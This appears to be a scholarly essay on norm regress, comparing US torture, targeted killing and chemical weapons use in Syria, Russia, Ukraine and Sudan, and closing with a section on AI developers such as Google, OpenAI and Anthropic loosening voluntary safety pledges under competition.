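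In October 2026, Russia and 17 other states asked the UN Secretary-General to review his mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The mechanism dates from 1987, and he can use it without the Security Council's approval. The 18 states argued that its rules had not changed since the General Assembly approved them in 1990, as Kazakov (2026) reports in *Россия и еще 17 стран призвали ООН пересмотреть механизм расследования химатак*. The rules may well need revision, since laboratory methods have improved greatly. But if the review adopted the conditions that Russia demanded of the JIM, such as compulsory visits to the scene, a government at war could block an investigation by keeping the scene too dangerous to reach.

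## The chemical weapons ban since Syria

In October 2013 Price, the historian of the taboo, argued in a guest post on Duck of Minerva that the Ghouta attack was reinforcing the ban on chemical weapons. Many people believed that the ban had collapsed when Obama did not bomb Syria in response. Price relied on the political scientists Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie, who had argued in 1986 that a norm can stay valid after someone breaks it, depending on how the offender justifies the breach and how others respond.

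Both sides in Syria denied using gas, which suggested to Price that nobody who wanted to be accepted as a legitimate government could admit to it. Governments, journalists and the public protested widely, and Syria joined the CWC. Price thought this reaction broke with an older habit of quietly tolerating gas attacks outside the industrialised world, which had still shaped the muted response to Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s.

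Price was writing before the chlorine campaign of 2014. In Good Authority in April 2017, he called the apparent sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun "yet another blow" to the norm. He still did not expect gas to become routine in future wars, because everyone accused of using it, even Islamic State, had denied doing so. *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (Price 2019) weighed the violations against the indicators of a norm's robustness and concluded that the overall trend did not point to erosion. This was a weaker claim than his argument six years earlier that the norm was being reinforced.

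The smaller claim is much easier to defend, but denials mainly show what governments think they can say in public. Assad's government kept denying that it used chemical weapons through more than 300 attacks, so the need to deny did little to restrain it.

### What the optimistic reading leaves out

In *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* (E-International Relations, March 2016), Brett Edwards and Mattia Cacciatori object that optimists treat states as reliable guardians of the ban, even though states, and not only pariah states, have often found chemical weapons attractive. They cite the historian Ulf Schmidt, who found that Allied forces came very close to launching a full-scale chemical attack in the Second World War.

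Edwards and Cacciatori argue mainly that a taboo keeps people from thinking about the forbidden act, and so from asking why it is forbidden and exactly what the ban covers. Diplomats then put off awkward cases to keep the ban clear, and the ban may weaken in the areas they ignore. Edwards and Cacciatori worry most about incapacitating agents, chemicals meant to knock people out. Russian forces used one to end the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, and the gas killed at least 125 hostages. A government can keep such agents for police work and then use them on a battlefield in a conflict that is part war and part counter-terrorism. Edwards and Cacciatori give riot-control agents such as pepper spray as a milder example of the same problem.

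Bentley (2016) argues in *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* that politicians used the taboo strategically to advance their own policies, and that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse. Strategic use does not show that the ban was weak, since nobody gains by invoking a rule that others do not believe in. Repeated opportunism could still damage the ban, however. False claims about Iraqi weapons, for example, made British members of parliament more sceptical in 2013. Bentley's second argument concerns the ban's effect on Syrians, which is separate from its strength.

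The political scientist Betcy Jose had raised a similar concern in a 2013 Foreign Affairs article, which Charli Carpenter discussed on Duck of Minerva. States banned gas partly because it harms civilians indiscriminately. Jose argued that the people of Ghouta died because the Syrian government broke the rule against deliberately attacking civilians, and that the choice of weapon was secondary. In her view, other governments were protecting the less important norm by punishing the use of gas while tolerating other mass killing. She also suggested that their silence about earlier massacres had helped make the gas attacks possible, so enforcing the rule on civilians might have prevented both.

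Carpenter thought the explanation was power. Strong states have their own reasons to ban poison, because it lets the weak threaten them, whereas the protection of civilians rests mainly on moral principle. A reader of her post added that chemical weapons violations are easier to prove, because finding sarin is enough, whereas investigators who find dead civilians still have to prove that someone meant to kill them.

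Price replied that he did not think death by gas was necessarily worse than death by other weapons. He wrote that about 100,000 people had died in Syria without any country taking meaningful action, and that only gas had moved countries to act. If nobody would have acted anyway, concern about gas took nothing away from other victims. Later events gave both Price and Jose some support. Western governments fired missiles after two gas attacks, and in April 2018 Perry Cammack of the Carnegie Endowment expected barrel bombs to go on killing far more Syrians than gas had (Young, 2018, *Has the Use of Chemical Weapons Become A New Norm*). But nobody has shown that those governments would have protected civilians if they had cared less about gas. Jose's strongest support on this point is that diplomats' time is limited, and The Century Foundation finds that disputes over Assad's chemical weapons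 strongly influenced four years of peacemaking.

### Poisonings in Kuala Lumpur, Salisbury and Russia

In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died soon afterwards. Malaysian government chemists identified the agent. North Korea, which has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, denied involvement. A year later the United States formally blamed the North Korean government and added to the many sanctions already in place.

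In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman who later came into contact with the poison, died. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed. The OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity but did not say where it came from. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied responsibility. Western governments expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions.

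The Foreign Policy Research Institute's 2025 analysis, *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons*, treats Novichok as a loophole because Russia never declared it and export controls left out its ingredients. But the gap was only in the lists of chemicals that governments must report, so Novichok weapons were still illegal, as chlorine weapons are. In 2019 the treaty's members added Novichok agents to the list with the strictest controls.

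In August 2020 a Novichok nearly killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. He recovered in Germany, returned to Russia and died in prison in February 2024. Two years later five European governments announced that they had conclusively confirmed the presence of epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs, in samples from his body. In FCDO's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), they called poisoning "highly likely" to be the cause of death and inferred Russia's responsibility from its means, motive and opportunity, since Navalny was in its custody. Russia had said that he died of natural causes.

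The five governments reported Russia to the OPCW, and sanctions followed in July 2026. The European Union sanctioned six Russians, whom the Center for Investigative Journalism's *Евросоюз ввел санкции против шести россиян* (2026) describes as military scientists and researchers. Britain sanctioned two research staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*. Sanctions on a few individuals do very little harm to the Russian state.

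### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

The best-documented chemical in the war in Ukraine is CS, a common tear gas. CS seldom kills in the open, but it can drive soldiers out of a trench and into the line of fire. The CWC forbids armies to use it in this way.

In November 2026 the OPCW published, at Ukraine's request, the results of a Ukrainian investigation into an attack near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, on 20 September 2024, according to Укрінформ's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) reports that investigators linked a CS tear gas grenade dropped by a drone to Russian forces, and that international laboratories confirmed the chemical was CS. Ukrainian prosecutors have also named a Russian commander as a suspect in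 a related series of attacks.

Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that the OPCW considered Ukraine's handling of the evidence to have met its standards. That makes the identification of CS hard to dispute, but the attribution to Russia is Ukraine's own. The Russian envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, claimed that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. About 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report.

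The accusation about chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War now used mainly as a pesticide, is graver. The US State Department concluded in May 2024 that Russian forces had used it, and the Ukrainian press has continued to report its use, for example in *Хлорпікрин і CS на фронті* (Купновицька, 2026). The United States and Britain imposed sanctions in 2024, and Britain's targets included the Russian army's chemical defence troops.

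Russia denies the charges and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons itself. Tarabrin told the OPCW in July 2026 that Ukrainian troops had fired chloropicrin munitions on 6 January and 17 April, and had earlier mined and blown up tanks of ammonia and acids, according to Vesti's *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (2026). Vesti is a Russian state news site, and its article cites no independent finding to support his claims.

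Edwards and Cacciatori warned that riot-control agents could quietly undermine the ban. These agents have since put it under strain, but other governments have not ignored the problem.

### Chlorine in Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In October 2025 the broadcaster France 24 reported that aircraft had dropped barrels of chlorine on the Garri military base on 5 September 2024 and on the Al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, eight days later. Earlier in 2025 the United States had imposed sanctions, largely because of the suspected chlorine programme.

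Much more evidence appeared in September 2026. The New York Times's *Sudan Military Faces Scrutiny Over Chlorine Bombs* (2026) summarises a leaked dossier of photographs, videos and intercepted messages. It describes a secret unit that made chlorine munitions, partly with chlorine from a civilian water treatment plant, and tried to erase the evidence after the Americans detected the programme. The dossier suggests that the army's chief, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, knew of it directly. The Washington Post reported a stockpile of 290 munitions, based on material from Middle Eastern security officials, whose governments may have their own interests in the war. More than two dozen intelligence officials, weapons inspectors and human rights experts found the material credible, but said that proof would require access to sites and witnesses.

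allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) describes an investigation by former OPCW officials, who interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two of them, interviewed separately, described a military aircraft over the Al-Jaili refinery, barrel-like objects and a strange smell. The RSF held the refinery at the time. About 20 workers developed acute breathing problems. The team judged the symptoms consistent with an airborne irritant but could not identify the substance, and did not conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon. The refinery clinic's records, if they survive, could help settle the question.

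The army called the allegations baseless and threatened to sue The New York Times. On 24 November 2026, the CWC's members approved a list of African members for the OPCW's Executive Council that leaves Sudan out from May 2027. allAfrica presents this as a diplomatic setback, but Rwanda lost its seat in the same change, so it may just be ordinary rotation.

### Whether Syria set the example

In April 2017 US Secretary of State Rex Tillerson warned that Assad was normalising the use of chemical weapons and that others might then adopt them. Since 2013, after about 25 years without a large-scale attack, the governments of Syria, North Korea, Russia and Sudan have all faced serious accusations of using them. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

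Timing alone does not show that Syria influenced a later chemical attack. Better evidence would be planning papers that mentioned Syria, or Syrian technicians or weapon designs in another country's programme. Another sign would be that a government with the means and motive to use gas had held back until it saw Assad go unpunished.

The poisonings offer no such evidence. Soviet chemists developed Novichok decades earlier, and states were poisoning opponents abroad long before the Syrian war. Russia is a more plausible case because its diplomats had learned in New York and The Hague how easily a powerful state can obstruct enforcement. Yet its reported use of tear gas against soldiers in trenches has an obvious military purpose and little in common with gassing villages far behind the front.

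Sudan's alleged attacks resemble Syria's most closely, with chlorine in barrels dropped from aircraft on enemy-held places. But chlorine is cheap and easy to find, and the army had its own motive. allAfrica's *Leaked Intelligence Sheds New Light On Sudan Military's Alleged Chlorine Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the army began the programme in 2024 to gain an advantage over the RSF. In 2017, seven years before the attack on the refinery, Price had mentioned worrying allegations against Sudan. Sudanese commanders may have expected light punishment because Assad had received it, but that is an inference. The intercepted messages are the evidence most likely to show whether they had Syria in mind.

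### The ban in late 2026

Compliance with the ban is worse than it was in 2012. But since the Douma attack in April 2018, researchers have recorded no chemical attack with a similar death toll, and most armies at war do not use gas.

Third parties react more strongly to chemical attacks than they did to Iraq's in the 1980s, but the reaction comes from a limited group. The International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons (2026), which promised in March to help prosecute offenders, consists of 40 states and the European Union. It includes the United States and most of Europe, but not China, India, Brazil or South Africa. Natasha Lander, a policy analyst, told Young in 2018 that without concrete penalties gas would become a tacitly accepted weapon of war. Her warning still applies, because sanctions on Russian officials have not stopped reports of chemical attacks in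 Ukraine.

Implementation of the ban has improved in some ways and worsened in others. The OPCW has gained the power to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, but the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026).

Concordance has held up best. Price counted six states outside the CWC in 2013 and four in 2017, and neither Russia nor Sudan has responded to the accusations by leaving it or defending the use of gas. Kommersant's *Россия призвала к разработке конвенции против химического терроризма* (2026) reports that Russia called for a new convention against chemical terrorism in October 2026, and that its complaints against Ukraine included the use of riot-control agents. Russia therefore accepts that the ban covers tear gas on the battlefield.

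Accused governments also continue to deny using chemical weapons. At the OPCW's November conference, Sudan's delegation reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to the CWC and said a national committee was checking the allegations, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). Assad's government had announced a similar inquiry in 2016.

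## What sets regress off: the cases compared

A trigger is a condition that leads a state to break or rewrite a prohibition it had kept. American torture, American targeted killing and the Syrian gas attacks all began under security pressure. But many governments under security pressure obey the same bans, so pressure alone explains little. The table compares the three cases on eight more specific conditions.

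| Candidate trigger | US torture | US targeted killing | Syrian gas attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shock | Yes, the attacks of 11 September | Partly, since the legal argument dates from 1989 | No, the war worsened over 21 months |
| Threat to survival | No, though officials feared another mass attack | No | Often, but not at Douma in 2018 |
| Belief that the banned act works | Yes | Yes | Probably, judging by the targets |
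| Vague definition | Yes, "severe" pain | Yes, "assassination" had no definition | No, but chlorine attacks were hard to prove |
| Enemy placed outside the law | Yes, no prisoner-of-war status | Yes, combatants without a soldier's protections | Partly, as "terrorists", but Syria never said the ban excluded them |
| Secrecy | Yes, at first | Partly | Denial abroad, while the victims knew who had attacked them |
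| Low expected punishment | Yes, legal opinions shielded interrogators | Yes, the government rejected court review | Yes for chlorine, less clearly for sarin |
| Protecting ally | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, Russia |

Only two conditions clearly hold in all three cases. Officials believed that the forbidden act worked, and they expected little punishment for it. Russia's protection of Syria falls under the second condition, because it gave Assad the safety from punishment that the United States had through its own power and Security Council veto.

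The other conditions mostly affected how fast the ban gave way and what form the breach took. The CIA first used the waterboard less than a year after the attacks of 11 September, so a shock probably speeds regress up, but Assad's government began to use gas without one. The definition of torture was vague enough for American lawyers to reinterpret. The ban on chemical weapons plainly covered chlorine used as a weapon, so Syria denied using it instead of reinterpreting the ban. Secrecy kept objectors out of the decision, but it also shows that officials expected condemnation.

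The comparison has two weaknesses. The American cases involve the same government, the same enemy and some of the same lawyers, so they are not independent. All three cases also involve a ban that weakened, and governments that kept to a ban may have faced the same conditions. Larger studies and cases of restraint can help with both problems.

### Terrorism and abuse in many countries

Piazza and Walsh (2009), in *Transnational Terror and Human Rights*, tested whether governments restrict rights after attacks by foreign or cross-border terrorists. They compared the number of attacks each year in about 144 countries from 1981 to 2003 with scores for torture, killings by officials, disappearances, political imprisonment and five civil liberties. They controlled for democracy, civil and international war, wealth, population and membership of the main human rights covenant.

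Governments that suffered more attacks killed and "disappeared" more people, but they did not torture measurably more. Their civil liberties scores did not change either. The results for killings and disappearances met only a loose standard of statistical significance in the main test, but were firmer when the researchers counted victims instead of attacks.

The size of the effect depends on how much terrorism a country suffers. Going from no attacks to 181, the highest number in the data, raised the chance of the worst score by 66 percentage points for disappearances and 70 for killings. A civil war raised it by 25 and 39 points respectively. But going from no attacks to the 75th percentile raised it by less than a tenth of a point. More than 95 per cent of the yearly records showed fewer than ten attacks, so terrorism at the level most countries experience had almost no effect.

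The result for torture may partly reflect how researchers learn of it. Torture that leaves no marks is harder to detect than killing, which leaves a body. Piazza and Walsh point out that waterboarding, sleep deprivation and isolation leave no marks.

*Who Tortures the Terrorists?* (Conrad, Conrad and colleagues 2014), a later study with two of the same researchers, found that the result also depends on who does the torturing. It used Amnesty International's allegations from 1995 to 2005 and separated torture by soldiers from torture by police and prison guards. The researchers argued that armies usually know little about foreign terrorist groups and may torture to make up for it, while police have local informants and deal mainly with terrorists at home.

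By one estimate, twenty cross-border attacks in a year raised the chance that a country's army tortured systematically from about 3 per cent to about 24 per cent, though the data would also fit a figure as low as 8 per cent or as high as 46. Twenty domestic attacks raised it by less than one percentage point. The effect of cross-border attacks was strongest in the most democratic countries and absent in the most autocratic. Few countries suffer twenty such attacks in a year. The finding fits the American case well because a democracy tortured foreigners whom it blamed for an attack from abroad. The match is imperfect, though, because the estimate covers armies and the CIA is not part of the armed forces.

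Neither study can fully separate cause from effect, because abuse may also produce terrorism. Walsh and Piazza (2010), in *Why Respecting Physical Integrity Rights Reduces Terrorism*, found that governments that refrained from torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment consistently suffered fewer attacks. They suggest that abuse makes it harder to gather intelligence and reduces a government's support at home and abroad. If they are right, the belief that such methods work is often mistaken as well as dangerous.

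### Why torture is hard to stop

The conditions that start a violation may differ from those that keep it going. Conrad and Moore (2010), in *What Stops the Torture?*, examined which governments that were already torturing stopped. A state that tortured in one year had a 93 per cent chance of doing so in the next. If that chance stayed constant, almost half of all torturing states would torture every year for the next ten years.

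Conrad and Moore treat torture as a problem of supervision, in which leaders decide whether to restrain their jailers and interrogators. Governments rarely stopped torturing while they faced violent opposition. Once the violence ended, those with a free press and elections open to all adults were considerably more likely to stop. But governments in which many bodies could block a change of policy were less likely to stop.

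That last result points to a risk in checks and balances, since a legislature or coalition partner that can block a new abuse can also block the reform that would end an old one. In the United States, the executive began the CIA programme in secret, without asking the bodies that might have refused, and Obama ended it by executive order. The programme was therefore unusually easy to stop, and would be unusually easy to restart if Congress had not put the limits on interrogation into a statute.

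### Desperation and attacks on civilians

A threat to a state's survival seems the most obvious trigger, and the best evidence for it comes from a different ban, the one on attacking civilians. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) examines why governments deliberately attacked civilians in wars between states from 1816 to 2003. It finds that they were more likely to do so when a long war of attrition made them desperate to win and to save their own soldiers' lives, or when they wanted to annex land and saw the people living there as a threat.

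A desperate government attacks civilians after its first plans fail, as Britain did when it tried to starve Germany during the First World War. A government that wants land has a reason to attack them from the start. Syria's war was a civil war, so Downes's findings do not strictly cover it, but both motives resemble Assad's, since his army was short of men and wanted to empty or subdue rebel towns.

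The American cases fit Downes's argument much less well. The United States was neither losing a war of attrition nor annexing territory when it authorised waterboarding and the strike in Yemen. D'Ambruoso's history of American interrogation also counts against desperation as an explanation, since some of the worst American conduct in the Philippines came between mid-1901 and 1902, when the war was nearly over. Desperation is therefore a powerful trigger in some wars but not a necessary one.

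Downes also doubts that hatred of an enemy sets off attacks on civilians. According to Kinsella (2008), who reviews his 2008 book and another on the subject in *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, Downes finds that governments start to call an enemy barbarous as a war becomes more severe. The label then helps to justify harsher methods. The order of events in Washington fits his finding, because the 9/11 attacks came before the decision that al-Qaeda's fighters had no rights as prisoners of war.

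But his data leave out the wars in which such labels may have mattered most. MacDonald, in *Civilized Barbarism*, compiled 193 colonial wars from the same period and argues that colonial powers had strategic, normative and institutional reasons of their own to harm civilians. The war against al-Qaeda resembled those conflicts in some ways, since the enemy had no state and had signed no treaties. So in some wars, putting an enemy outside the law probably does more than speed up regress, even though in others it follows the fighting.

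### How a ban can make the forbidden act look effective

Officials who approve a banned act usually expect it to work, often on thin evidence. D'Ambruoso's unusual explanation is that the ban itself encourages this belief. Some politicians and soldiers think whoever is willing to break the rules has an advantage in war. They take civilised states' ban on torture as a sign that it must be a strong weapon, and they consider those who obey the ban naive.

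He finds this attitude in American institutions long before 2001. The wartime intelligence service from which the CIA grew thought war favoured those who pushed limits, and it specialised in spying when many people considered it dishonourable. President Eisenhower believed the United States had to bend some rules in secret to fight the communists, and under him the CIA expanded its experiments with drugs and hypnosis.

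D'Ambruoso argues that after 11 September the architects of the interrogation policy chose the CIA mainly because it could get round the usual standards. They did not look for the most experienced interrogators or compare how well different methods worked. They focused on whether the methods were legal and assumed they would work. Five days after the attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that the government would have to work "the dark side".

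The argument seems to conflict with d'Ambruoso's other explanation, that the ban is too vague. If nobody can say exactly what counts as torture, a method isn't clearly forbidden, so its being forbidden can't make it attractive. He replies that officials regarded the approved methods as both harsh enough to break a prisoner and mild enough to be legal. The phrase "enhanced interrogation" conveyed both ideas.

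D'Ambruoso's argument is limited because every serious prohibition marks an act as forbidden, yet most governments draw no conclusion from this about how well the act works. A ban can tempt only people who already believe that breaking rules helps them win. His later book, *American Torture from the Philippines to Iraq*, describes such a belief among officials who envy autocrats for being free of the rules that bind democracies. It is also hard to tell from documents whether an official thought torture worked because it was forbidden or because it caused pain.

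The argument partly applies to gas. The ban helps to keep gas rare, and Price argues that this rarity helps to keep it frightening. In Eastern Ghouta, gas spread fear out of proportion to the damage it did. The ban made the weapon more effective in this case, so Assad's commanders may have been right about its power, whereas the CIA's planners were wrong about the power of torture.

Strachan (2008), in *Victims of War*, a critical review of Downes's book, gives another example of a doubtful belief passing from one war to the next. British leaders hoped hunger would turn Germans against the Kaiser, and came to think it had done so in 1918. Strachan argues that the German high command sought an armistice because of its military position. The Allies nevertheless hoped in 1944 that bombing would turn Germans against Hitler, and it did not. Strachan thinks democracies are especially prone to this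 mistake because they believe a people can overthrow its rulers.

### Democracies that held back after a shock

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Both governments faced a sudden shock, a public that wanted protection and an enemy linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda, but neither set up secret prisons or wrote legal opinions to permit torture.

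Spain tried 28 people in open court in 2007 over the Madrid bombings, and the judges convicted 21. In Britain, Tony Blair asked Parliament for the power to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge. The House of Commons refused in November 2005 but accepted 28 days, twice the previous limit. A month later, the country's highest court ruled that British courts could not use evidence that foreign officials had obtained by torture. Both countries tightened their laws, but through institutions that could refuse the government.

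D'Ambruoso attributes the better European record to policymakers' rules for the grey area next to torture, which left interrogators less room to claim that a harsh method was something milder. Spain and Britain had also seen officials answer for earlier abuses. In 1998 a Spanish court convicted a former interior minister over the kidnapping of a man mistaken for a Basque terrorist. In 1972 Britain banned hooding and four other interrogation methods after using them in Northern Ireland, and the case still reached the European Court of Human Rights.

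The contrast with the United States is weaker than it looks. The attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people, far more than the European bombings. By the summer of 2005, the photographs from Abu Ghraib had also shown how harsh methods could damage a government's reputation. Britain's restraint did not extend to its soldiers or its allies. British troops in Basra hooded detainees in 2003, three decades after the ban, and one of their prisoners, Baha Mousa, died of his injuries. In 2018 a parliamentary committee reported 232 cases in which British personnel continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected mistreatment.

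Expected punishment explains this uneven record better than shock does. British officials would have faced police, judges and newspapers if they had tortured a suspect in London, but they ran a much smaller risk of punishment when they sent questions to a foreign jailer.

### Losing without gas

A threat to survival is not enough to make a government use banned weapons. Germany did not use nerve agents in 1945, although it had thousands of tonnes of them and its leaders were fighting to the death. The Allies had large stocks of other gases and controlled the air, and German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too. Hitler could expect any gas attack to bring a worse one on German cities.

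Iraq provides a comparison within one government. In early 1991, Saddam Hussein's army did not use gas on the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait, which had threatened severe retaliation. Weeks later, he faced an uprising in southern Iraq by rebels who could not retaliate. American-led investigators concluded after 2003 that his helicopters had dropped sarin bombs on them. The rebels also threatened his rule more directly than the coalition did, so he had a stronger motive to use gas and less to fear from using it.

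Muammar Gaddafi still had mustard gas when Libyan rebels overthrew him in 2011, but he did not use it. Libya had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and destroyed its declared chemical bombs, so he had fewer ways to deliver the gas than Assad did. NATO aircraft were also attacking his forces, and no great power was protecting him. He may therefore have held back because he expected to be punished, but a shortage of usable weapons could also explain his restraint.

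In late November 2024 rebels began an advance that reached Damascus in less than two weeks and toppled Assad. The threat to his rule was greater than at any time in the war, yet no confirmed gas attack followed. Inspectors have since found undeclared munitions, though Syria reported that they were empty. The army collapsed so quickly that its commanders may have had neither the time nor the loyal crews to use gas. The 2018 missile strikes may also still have worried them. A government whose survival is threatened has a motive to use banned weapons, but it also needs working weapons, obedient forces and some hope of escaping the consequences.

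### Leaving a treaty openly

A government that no longer wants to obey a ban can sometimes lawfully withdraw from it. Several of Russia's neighbours have recently withdrawn from treaties on weapons that keep killing civilians after a war ends. The 1997 landmine treaty bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. A 2008 convention bans cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area.

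In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Its government said that regional security had worsened and that it needed every effective means of defence, while Russia, which had never joined, was using cluster munitions in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined either.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all left the landmine treaty. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly. They wanted their armies to have more freedom to choose how to defend the border. Finland gave similar reasons, and its parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025,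 Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026.

Ukraine could not leave in this way because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. This rule prevents a government from dropping the ban when it most wants to. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

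These withdrawals share three conditions with the American and Syrian cases. The governments felt threatened, they believed that the banned weapon worked, and they expected little punishment, since leaving the treaty is legal and their allies included the United States, which had never joined it. But they withdrew openly, without redefining what counts as a mine or claiming that the enemy had no rights, and their ministers promised to respect the laws of war and protect civilians.

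This openness let parliaments debate the decision and other governments know exactly who was still bound, and a later government can rejoin. But it also harms the norm in a way that hidden breaches do not, because five democracies have now said publicly that they need a weapon they had promised never to use. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, they are disputing the validity of the ban for states in their position. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty, so the threat did not make withdrawal inevitable, though Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's.

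The United States could have withdrawn from the Convention against Torture, and Syria from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the bans on torture and on using chemical weapons would still have bound them. Leaving would also have signaled an intention to torture or to use chemical weapons, which neither government was willing to admit. When a banned practice carries a strong stigma, a threatened government is therefore more likely to stay in the treaty and cheat, or reinterpret the rule, than to leave openly, as it might with a less universal ban such as the one on landmines.

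### Whether norms hold only while they are cheap

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and self-interest, argue that governments obey a norm while it does little harm to their interests and drop it when the harm grows. The withdrawals near Russia support this view, as does much of the evidence in Downes's *Targeting Civilians in War*. In the Gulf War of 1991, American aircraft bombed a bunker in Baghdad without knowing that civilians were sheltering there, and killed 200 to 300 of them. Officials then ruled out almost all further strikes on the city. Downes argues that quick victories over much weaker enemies let democracies show such restraint. He concludes that the wish to win with the smallest losses usually prevails when it conflicts with humane conduct.

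Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, adds that democracies kill more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars, and about as many as autocracies do in wars of attrition. Elected leaders answer to voters, who want their own soldiers home alive, so public accountability can weaken a norm that protects foreigners. Conrad and colleagues' finding about armies in democracies is consistent with this.

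Schmidt and Sikkink found that democracies resisted American torture most consistently where domestic courts and other institutions could enforce the ban. Governments such as the Irish and the Dutch accepted friction with a powerful ally, which did them real harm, though less than an attack on their own countries would have done.

The consequences that courts attached to torture came from the norm against it, because earlier governments had ratified the treaties, passed the criminal laws and accepted the jurisdiction of the European Court. A realist can fairly answer that these governments were still choosing the course that harmed them least, but a realist account of their restraint also has to explain where those consequences came from.

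The realist account also has trouble explaining why governments passed up low-risk opportunities, such as the scores of wars Price cites in which a state with gas did not use it on an enemy that had none. Part of the explanation may be that gas was not very useful in those wars, or that the armies feared condemnation. But if fear of condemnation held them back when the enemy could not retaliate in kind, then the norm was restraining them.

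A government can also change the punishment it expects before it breaks a rule. The Justice Department's opinions lowered the risk of punishment for the CIA's interrogators, and Russia's vetoes lowered it for Assad. Schmidt and Sikkink use the institutions around officials and a few private conversations to infer what punishment the officials expected. A more direct test would need records from officials who considered a banned method and rejected it, but governments have had much less reason to investigate those decisions than the ones that led to scandal.

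## Whether competition over AI supplies the same triggers

Torture and poison gas were already firmly banned when the United States and Syria used them. No comparable ban covers advanced AI. The European Union forbids some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, but no country has made it illegal to build an AI system because it is too capable. The existing restraints are voluntary pledges by the companies that develop the most capable models and a few laws that mainly require those companies to publish their safety plans. Stricter limits exist only as bills and proposals.

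Strictly speaking, norm regress cannot happen with advanced AI yet, because there is no established norm to weaken. In Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, limits on advanced AI are still at the stage where campaigners try to win governments over. Competition could stop a norm from getting any further, and this would be harder to notice than a breach because nobody would have broken a rule. Opponents of limits also have the advantage that Bloomfield describes for defenders of the status quo, since supporters of limits have to show both that unlimited development is dangerous and that their limits would work.

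The companies' pledges still allow a small test, because three leading developers have loosened theirs since 2025.

### Three pledges that companies loosened

In 2018, after Google's staff protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed uses of AI that the company would not pursue. They included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms", as Data Center Dynamics reports. On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. The announcement, *Responsible AI*, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. It did not mention weapons or say that Google had dropped anything.

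Google now promises to assess whether the benefits of its work substantially outweigh the risks, and to respect widely accepted principles of international law. Its new principles allow it to weigh the benefits and risks of weapons work, which the old list excluded from deliberation, as Kutz's filter does. In a letter to Google, Senator Markey's office objected to the "vague language" that had replaced the pledge.

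OpenAI wrote an exception for competition into its safety rules before it needed one. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement must have safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" must have them during development. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust these requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

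Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and the condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, another may add little risk by comparison, so many adjustments could meet the condition. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is firmer, but it would let OpenAI's safeguards fall to just above those of the least careful developer.

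Anthropic gave up the most demanding promise, which was to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It made that commitment in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with two lists in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first covers what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

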